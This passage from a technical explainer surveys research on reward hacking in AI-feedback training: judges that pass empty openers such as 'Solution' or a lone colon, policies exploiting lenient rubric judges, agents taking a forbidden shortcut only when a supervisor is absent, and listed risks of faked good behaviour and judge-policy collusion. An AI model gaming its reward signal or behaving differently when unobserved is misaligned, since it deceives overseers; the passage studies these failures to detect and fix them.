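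Swapping the order of the answers also fails to remove self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. The usual precaution is to have a model from a different family grade the result. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and treats a wide gap between their scores as a sign of hacking.

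How much harm a judge's bias does depends on whether the policy finds it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy begins to exploit them. They analyse separately how easily a policy can discover each bias and how far it can exploit it. A rare phrase that earns full marks may do no damage if the policy never writes it, while a small bonus for length is easy to find.

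### Agreement with people on harder tasks

Lee and colleagues' best AI judge agreed with human choices on 78% of summary pairs, which they compare with the 73–77% agreement among the dataset's human annotators. This comparison makes the judge look better than it is, because the researchers had kept only the pairs on which a human annotator was confident.

AI judges agree with human labels less often when the material is harder. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested several judges on VerifyBench and its harder version, which are human-annotated tests in which the judge compares an answer with a reference solution. Agreement fell from 95.7% to 88.8% for OpenAI's o1, from 95.0% to 85.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 94.2% to 84.3% for GPT-4o.

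*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that decide whether answers in medicine and science meet a written criterion. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Against human experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. This is within the range of agreement between experts. The table shows how often cheaper or older judges agreed with the panel's majority on medical answers.

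| Judge | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The last judge's errors are nearly all false positives, which are more dangerous in training than false negatives because a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly passes. The best judges also seem to agree with one another more than with experts. The two kinds of agreement are measured differently, so the gap is only suggestive, but we would expect it if models share mistakes that experts don't make.

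### Full marks for an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues found a much cruder weakness after one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, the stored answer and the policy's answer, and only had to classify whether the two answers matched. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", but the judge kept marking them as matches.

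The researchers then tried ten such responses, including a colon and a single blank space, on five sets of questions, where any pass was a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positives | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
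| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa on 500 ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4o does, but it accepts empty text more than four times as often. Measuring agreement on ordinary answers misses this problem because they never consist of just a colon. The problem shows up during training, when the policy can write anything.

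The bottom row shows the team's repair. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing examples for training a judge. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. This matters because similar phrases also fool judges, as "Mental process" did to GPT-4o on 16.1% of GSM8K questions. The repair targets empty openings, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that appear to check the work, could also fool judges.

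Hiding the question from the judge also cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it and then grades its own solution. The method suits mathematics, where comparing two final answers is enough. On a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Larger judges weren't safer. Among Qwen models, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted more empty answers than those with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which combined good judgment with few false positives. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A team should still test a judge on empty and irrelevant answers before training against it.

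### Why asking again helps only in part

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose each verdict is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two verdicts are wrong or if all three are:

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3=0.104$$

If an AI judge is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts lowers the error rate to 10.4%. If a bias misleads the judge on the same 20% of cases every time, all three verdicts are wrong on those cases and the error rate stays at 20%.

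Real judges are somewhere in between. Suppose a judge is always wrong on 10% of cases and makes independent errors on the rest, for a total error rate of 20%. A majority vote of three judgments is then wrong 13.1% of the time. More votes bring the rate closer to 10% but never below it.

In the ScalePRM study, repeated checks improved the step labels, but by less than they would have if the errors had been independent. Bai and colleagues improved their results slightly by averaging five rounds of reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 rounds lowered their judge's agreement with people from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed, and that averaging 4 rounds gave almost the same results. The randomness needed to get different verdicts may also have made each verdict worse.

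Zhao and colleagues tried to stop judge models from accepting empty answers by asking them for reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, although its rate on GSM8K rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. The 7-billion-parameter judge's average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Using judges from different developers should make their errors less similar, but not independent. Mahmoud and colleagues took 53,447 cases in which a training judge had passed a criterion that the whole panel rejected, and sorted them by type of mistake. The mix was the same for both training judges, though the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes.

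### Is the gain from the feedback or from a stronger teacher?

Policies trained with RLAIF often improve a great deal, but the AI labels may not explain all of the improvement. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open models first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. The second stage might appear to help only because GPT-4 is a better model than GPT-3.5.

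To test this, they trained several open models on the same set of user prompts in three ways:

- imitating GPT-3.5's answers;
- imitating GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's choices on the rest;
- imitating GPT-4's answers.

With GPT-4 as the judge, AI feedback raised the win rate of most models by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better in every case, and adding GPT-4's preferences after that helped little or not at all. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

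Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's own answers can only reinforce the best of them, and few are as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher's answers brings the student directly to the teacher's level. It can also be cheaper, since a judge must read two answers to compare them, while a teacher only has to write one.

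Self-preference may have raised the scores of models that had learned to write like GPT-4, because GPT-4 was the teacher, the source of preferences and the final judge. The Claude experiment has the same design and can't rule this out. Sharma and colleagues also used direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. A policy that keeps generating new answers during training might discover better ones. They expect AI feedback to work well if the comparisons include enough good answers and the labels are accurate. They limit their claim to AI feedback and warn against extending it to RLHF, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones.

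The best counter-evidence predates the critique. In Lee and colleagues' test of direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so there was no stronger teacher to imitate, and human raters still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. Work with small judges also counts against the critique. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) had a 13-billion-parameter model answer each question itself before comparing other answers with its own, and policies trained on its labels improved clearly on standard tests. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trained a weak model on a limited set of labelled comparisons and used it to label many more.

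So AI feedback can improve a policy even when the judge is no stronger than the policy. But a study that uses a stronger judge has to compare RLAIF with training the policy to imitate that judge before crediting the feedback for any gains. This critique matters less for a developer training the strongest model available, who has no better model to imitate.

### Rubrics as rewards

Constitutional AI applies the same few principles to every prompt. Many developers now use rubrics, which list criteria for one particular prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat the two as the same kind of object: a constitution states what matters before anyone has seen the question, and a rubric states what matters given the question. The judge marks each criterion k as met (s_k = 1) or not (s_k = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that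 the answer meets:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the pen problem might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 4 by 3 to find the cost | 3 | met | – | met | – |
| Subtracts that cost from 20 correctly | 3 | met | – | – | – |
| Gives the change as 8 dollars | 2 | met | met | – | – |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

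The rubric gives A and B different scores without a trained PRM, and anyone can read the criteria to see why. Rubrics can also score medical advice or essays, where no program can check the answer. But a careless judge might pass D on the second criterion, because "20 − 7 = 13" is a correct subtraction from 20. A's reward would also still be 1.00 if it contained several false remarks about pens, because no criterion forbids them.

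Mahmoud and colleagues studied both failures in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubric rewards, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and brought in their panel of three newer models only to evaluate the results. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

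| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, most of the new credit the policy was earning by the end of the weak-judge runs was for content missing from its answers. This held for policies of both 14 and 32 billion parameters. The judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often: it passed a criterion that the answer only partly met, gave credit for content that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the specific point required.

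Panel judgments are expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

The average is per token. As the policy learns the rubric, Δ rises towards zero. Within each run, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. The weak judge's own scores kept rising to the end, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

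Even with a strong judge, training in medicine improved answers by the rubric's criteria but made them worse in other ways. The panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

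The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. Facts that belong in an answer are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer could be wrong or tedious. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. This evidence is a correlation, and the team hasn't yet tested whether shifting weight towards penalties would fix the problem. Each configuration had only one training run, and models, not doctors, compared the whole answers. The panel favoured the shorter answers, though, so a bias towards length can't explain its verdict.

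Benchmark scores can also be misleading. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. But HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer includes, and judges who compared the same answers without a rubric again preferred the original model.

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins. The second approach seems better suited to rubrics that reward including content but lack penalties, because removing criteria at random can't add the missing penalties.

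### When human and AI labels fail together

Teams often use human and AI feedback on the same model, but the second source adds protection only if it catches failures that the first misses. Dung and Mai (2025) examine how much protection is gained by combining safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. That rises to 10% of cases if the methods always fail together, and nine of the ten then add no protection.

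The same reasoning works for two methods. If each fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both fail is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With p = 0.1, this is 1% when ρ is zero, 5.5% when ρ is one half and 10% when ρ is one.

Dung and Mai went through seven conditions under which a safety method might fail and judged which ones threaten RLHF and RLAIF. They found both methods vulnerable to the same five:

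- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour;
- later training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

RLAIF adds a sixth condition, collusion between the judge and the policy. The remaining condition, that a method is so burdensome that developers would be tempted to skip it, applies to neither method. Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, and it counts shared conditions without estimating ρ. Some of the overlap follows from the design, however, because both methods reward what looks good to a judge and use the same kind of training to pass that reward to the policy. A persuasive wrong answer to a hard question can deceive both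 a human judge and a model.

The judge may also share human biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers, because it was pretrained on human writing and many judges have been through RLHF. This may be one reason Lee and colleagues saw no improvement from adding AI labels to human ones. Their policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be chance.

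Other combinations may do better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work that uses a small set of careful human labels to correct a large set of biased AI ones, with proofs of when this recovers the human preferences. Suppose people and the AI judge both compare 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, and the judge picks the longer answer in 65% of them while people pick it in 50%. The team can then estimate how much the judge favors length and correct for it in all the AI labels. If people also pick the longer answer 65% of the time, the comparison shows no bias, and the policy will learn to write longer answers whichever labels it trains on.

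## What does GRPO do with a wrong reward?

GRPO cannot check whether the scores it receives are right. It cancels one kind of scoring error but leaves most others uncorrected, and its standard form adds two distortions.

### How one update works

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. One round goes as follows:

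1. The policy samples a group of G answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek used 64.
2. A scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. A limit called the clip restrains how far the update moves each token's probability.
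5. The objective subtracts a KL penalty.

The last two steps give token t of answer i the value

$$m_{i,t}=\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled the answer. The algorithm averages these values over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, and adjusts the policy to raise the result. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, say from 0.50 to 0.60, raising it further adds nothing to the objective, so the push on that token stops. The clip matters only when the policy takes several updates from the same batch of answers. DeepSeek took one update per batch, so ρ was always 1 and the clip did nothing.

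The older rule, PPO, uses the same clip but gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the remaining reward at each token. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because a reward model usually scores only the last token. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. This saves memory but gives no extra protection against a wrong reward. A critic learns from the same rewards, so if the scorer overrates solutions like B, the critic learns to predict high scores for them.

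### The original GRPO used a learned reward model

In the original GRPO work, Shao and colleagues used scores from a learned reward model. They built its training data with the Math-Shepherd method, which derives labels from final answers. They tried an outcome version, with one score per answer, and a process version, with one score per step. Many researchers now associate GRPO with programs that check final answers, a pairing that became popular with DeepSeek's later R1 model.

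Training with GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the process version beat the outcome version on both tests. This supports using step scores as a training reward, but only as measured by final-answer accuracy. The team did not measure how often right answers rested on wrong steps, and Monte Carlo labels tend to mark those steps as correct.

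Both versions also beat a simpler method that samples answers from the current policy, keeps the ones with a correct final answer and trains on them with equal weight. The researchers credit GRPO's ability to raise or lower the probability of some answers more than others. But the simpler method used an answer check and GRPO used a learned reward model, so the methods differed in both the reward and the update rule.

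Training made the majority vote over many samples more accurate, but it did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. It seems to have increased the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce, without adding many new ones.

DeepSeekMath notes that all these algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, although even the carefully labelled PRM800K reportedly has errors in about 20% of its annotations. Its partial remedy was to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% older data, and then continue training the policy with GRPO's calculations unchanged. This improved results, mostly in the first of two rounds.

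### The pen solutions as a group

Suppose the policy's four solutions to the pen problem form one group. A and B end in the right answer, so an exact check gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO therefore reinforces B's unsound method as much as A's sound one.

The process version of GRPO pools the step rewards from the whole group before normalising them. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Suppose an ideal PRM gives 1 to each sound step and 0 to a mistake and every step after it. The eight rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so each 1 becomes +1.29 and each 0 becomes −0.77.

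| Solution | Final-answer reward | Advantage of every token | Ideal step rewards | Advantage, first step | Advantage, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 1, 1 | +2.58 | +1.29 |
| B | 1 | +1 | 0, 0 | −1.55 | −0.77 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1, 0 | +0.52 | −0.77 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | −1.55 | −0.77 |

With ideal step rewards, training discourages B, and C's correct multiplication gets some credit even though its answer is wrong. That improvement comes entirely from the scorer, so a Monte Carlo PRM that passed both of B's steps would give B the same advantages as A. The process version of GRPO also adds up step values, so a policy can still gain by padding a solution with steps that score above the group's average.

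### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Write each reward as the answer's true quality q_i, plus an error b that is the same for the whole group, plus an error e_i that differs between answers. Subtracting the mean gives

$$r_i-\bar r=(q_i-\bar q)+(e_i-\bar e)$$

The shared error b cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a judge scores every answer to a geometry question 0.3 too low, the advantages don't change. Multiplying all the group's rewards by the same positive number has no effect either, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor. This suits preference models, whose scores have only relative meaning, and Shao and colleagues cite this as an argument for GRPO. An accurate critic would also remove most of a shared error, since it would learn to predict lower scores on geometry.

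Reward errors that differ between answers in a group remain after GRPO normalizes the rewards. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to any solution with a confident tone, and B and D have one. The rewards become 1, 1.2, 0 and 0.2, and the advantages are +0.78, +1.18, −1.18 and −0.78. GRPO now reinforces B more strongly than A. Most of the hacks described so far are of this type, since answers with extra length, padding, stock phrases or empty openings earn more than the others in their group.

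Dividing by the standard deviation can make such errors worse. Suppose all four answers are equally good and a judge scores them 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1, as large as those for two right and two wrong answers. If the 0.01 difference is random, it tends to average out over many groups, though it makes training noisier. If the judge always gives the extra 0.01 to longer answers, every such group pushes the policy towards length as strongly as a real difference in quality would. This could matter most late in training, when the answers in a group may differ little in quality and a small bias can decide their ranking.

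The policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same score, because every reward equals the mean. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and in practice the advantages are set to zero. If the policy fails a hard problem every time, an answer check gives it no information about how to improve. If it has learned to solve the pen problem only by B's method, every answer gets 1, so GRPO does not change the method.

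The ranking is also only relative. The best of four bad answers gets a positive advantage, so the policy moves towards it even if a developer would reject all four.

### Two biases in the standard formula

Even with a perfect reward, standard GRPO introduces biases that are not in the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) traced two of them to divisions in the formula.

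One bias comes from dividing by each answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 and 100 tokens gets a push of −0.01 per token. At 1,000 tokens the push is only −0.001, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token. The same division favors short right answers, which get a stronger push per token. Over time, the policy's wrong answers grow longer.

The answers of R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1, kept getting longer during training, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues think the length bias may explain part of the growth. They also found the same division by length in all five popular open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

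The other bias comes from the standard deviation. The table shows two groups of eight answers scored 1 or 0.

| Group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Without the division: right | Without the division: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 right, 1 wrong | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, but they still count for less than evenly split ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a group's total push is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. The 7–1 group's push is therefore 66% of the 4–4 group's under GRPO and 44% without the division. *What Broke & Why* describes GRPO as giving the most weight to almost-decided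 prompts and very little to evenly split ones, which is true of the single odd answer but not of the group as a whole.

Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses the plain difference from the mean and divides by a constant instead of each answer's length. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems with standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. A small test in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference in accuracy. After 80 steps on GSM8K, two Dr. GRPO runs of a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. Their average lead over standard GRPO is smaller than the difference between the two runs.

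Dr. GRPO also helps with the judge that scored equally good answers 0.70 and 0.71. The advantages shrink from 1 to 0.005, so that group affects the update much less than a group with real differences. However, the size of the update now depends on the scorer's scale. Neither version changes the order of the answers, so B still ties with A under an answer check.

Developers often drop the KL penalty when a program supplies the reward. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which a learned reward model is accurate, whereas a fixed rule doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. Their argument depends on the rule correctly scoring the unusual answers that the policy may learn to produce during training.

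### Hidden credit for shared openings

GRPO can treat steps differently even with one reward per answer, because answers in a group often begin with the same text and their advantages add up there. A and C both start with "4 × 3 = 12" and also share "20 − 12 =". Under the answer check, A's advantage of +1 and C's advantage of −1 cancel on this shared text. Only the last number, 8 in A and 7 in C, gets a net push, and that is where C went wrong.

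Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved more generally that GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with a PRM that scores each shared stretch of text by the average reward of the answers that begin with it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a common variant of GRPO that gives every token in a group equal weight.

The hidden PRM is a Monte Carlo estimate, much like the labels in Math-Shepherd, and it likewise can't detect a flawed step that leads to a right answer. No other solution in the group starts with B's "20 ÷ 4 = 5", and B's answer is right, so that step gets the full +1, while A's correct multiplication gets 0. The first token is worse. A, C and D all open with "4", and their advantages of +1, −1 and −1 add up to −1, so this group makes the policy less likely to start as A does and more likely to start as B does. With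 more samples, the estimates would move towards each opening's real success rate, which would reveal the flaw in B's method only on problems where it gives the wrong answer.

Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of six answers. In all but 12 of 6,700 groups, at least two answers shared an opening. A single shared opening token is enough to count, so this figure doesn't measure how much of each answer gets separate credit. The shared portion grew during training as the answers became more alike.

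Sullivan and Koller consider the push against the opening of a good answer a flaw, because it grows with the number of answers that share the opening. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's push by that number. It would cut the push on "4" from −1 to −⅓ and leave B's opening at +1. In a toy task where the best path shared its opening with several bad ones, λ-GRPO settled on the best path more often in all six settings. On five mathematics tests, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. The results were less convincing for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which improved from 8.4% to 10.0% in one setting and got slightly worse in the other.

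The theorem weakens the usual contrast between GRPO and step-level credit, but it concerns only credit assignment, not what the reward measures.

### A gap between observed and hidden reward

The harm from a wrong reward is easiest to see when experimenters keep a second score that they don't use in training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts small grid puzzles from earlier safety research so that language models can play them as text. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which is used in training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

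They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Two puzzles had flawed rewards:

- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it.
- In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it gets points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It can collect them by stepping on and off one tile.

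| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B | about 22 | about 0 |

Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both measures, with no such gap between them, so optimising the flawed reward produced the gap. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two puzzles stopped before converging, for budget reasons. The study didn't include PPO, so it gives no reason to think that GRPO is worse than other update rules. The behaviour can also occur without reinforcement learning on these puzzles. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers did not train, averaged 28.1 on the observed measure and 13.4 on the hidden one in Absent Supervisor.

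Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarded shortcut at once, and GRPO reinforces it before its group of sampled attempts contains a better alternative. They tried a version of GRPO that compares individual actions, but it made no difference on Absent Supervisor. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and showing the model ten past moves instead of two didn't help. A small bonus for varied output changed nothing on the flawed puzzles, and a larger one made the model incoherent.

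Exploration is probably only part of the explanation, because the observed reward barely favours the intended behaviour, if at all, even if the policy finds it. In Absent Supervisor, the safe path is longer, so it earns less than the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away. In Boat Race, a much larger untrained model that completed laps averaged a hidden reward of 48 but an observed reward of only 24, barely more than the 22 that the trick earned. A group with both behaviours would therefore provide very little evidence in favour of laps.

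Two other puzzles had rewards that matched what the designers wanted. In one, where the layout changes between training and testing, GRPO worked well at every model size. In the other, the agent must cross an island without entering the water. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. The agent loses a point for every step, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering until time ran out. In a group of failed attempts, drowning quickly therefore scored highest, and GRPO reinforced it. One run of a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal.

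### When random rewards seem to work

If a policy improves under GRPO, it is natural to conclude that the reward was a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that this can be badly wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on a set of 500 MATH problems, with five different rewards:

| Reward of 1 for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
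| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, on a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin-toss reward contains no information about the answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so every answer has an expected advantage of zero. Even when most answers are right, the reward can't improve the model by reinforcing them, because the answers GRPO penalises are mostly right too.

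The same rewards helped other models much less. OLMo and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards* links much of the gain to Qwen's existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, although it couldn't run any. It got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. So strengthening the habit can explain much of the gain without any new mathematical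 skill.

The team attributes the way random rewards strengthen what a model already tends to do to GRPO's clip. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012, whereas a token at 0.85 can't reach its limit, which would be 1.02. The clip therefore restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, which favours the model's existing tendencies. When the team removed the clip, one set of runs showed no comparable gain in 650 steps. But runs without the clip varied a lot with the random seed, and some improved by chance.

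Later work disputes this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains and argues that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in answer checking, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems the model had not seen.

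*Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the standard chat format lowers the Qwen model's starting score, so part of the gain may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the untrained model likewise scored 50.6% on MATH with its usual template and 69.0% with none. Random rewards raised the score to about 70.8%, so they may have helped little more than the right prompt would have. This comparison is approximate because the two teams used somewhat different test settings.

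Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, bounded the clip's effect and concluded that it is too small to act as a learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the policy less varied, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, so they reject contamination as a full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes the starting model and the prompt. If a model can already produce useful behaviour from the prompt, some random updates will by chance make that behaviour easier to use. When the researchers trained two versions of a model on the same answers and random rewards, one changed more than the other.

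*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, clip settings and models. Whatever the answer, a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is good, especially with a Qwen model, unless the same training with a meaningless reward does clearly worse.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) included such a control in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*. They used GRPO to reward a small Qwen model for writing answers that a second language model found likely. When the second model was an untrained network with random weights, AI judges still preferred the trained policy to the original 55.8% of the time. With a capable second model, they preferred it 70.0% of the time. The capable model's reward therefore can't be credited with the whole 20-point margin over an even split, since nearly 6 points also appeared with the untrained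 network.

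## How far can rules that check answers be trusted?

GRPO passes on whatever errors its scorer makes, so many developers replace the learned scorer with a program that checks the answer. The task's result must be something a program can check, such as a number or code. The method also needs a parser to find the result in the policy's text and a rule to score good results above bad ones. For the pen problem, the parser picks out the last number in "Her change is 8 dollars" and the rule compares it with the stored answer, 8.

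When a hand-written rule checks the answer, the policy has no learned scorer to exploit. Extra length and a confident tone don't raise the reward. A response consisting only of a colon, which several AI judges accepted, fails the check because it contains no number.

The rule checks only the result, so Solution B passes. So do solutions with Miracle Steps, where the answer is correct but the working doesn't lead to it. Essays and medical advice have no stored answer to check against. Even on a checkable task, the rule may leave out things the developers want.

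### Requirements outside the rule

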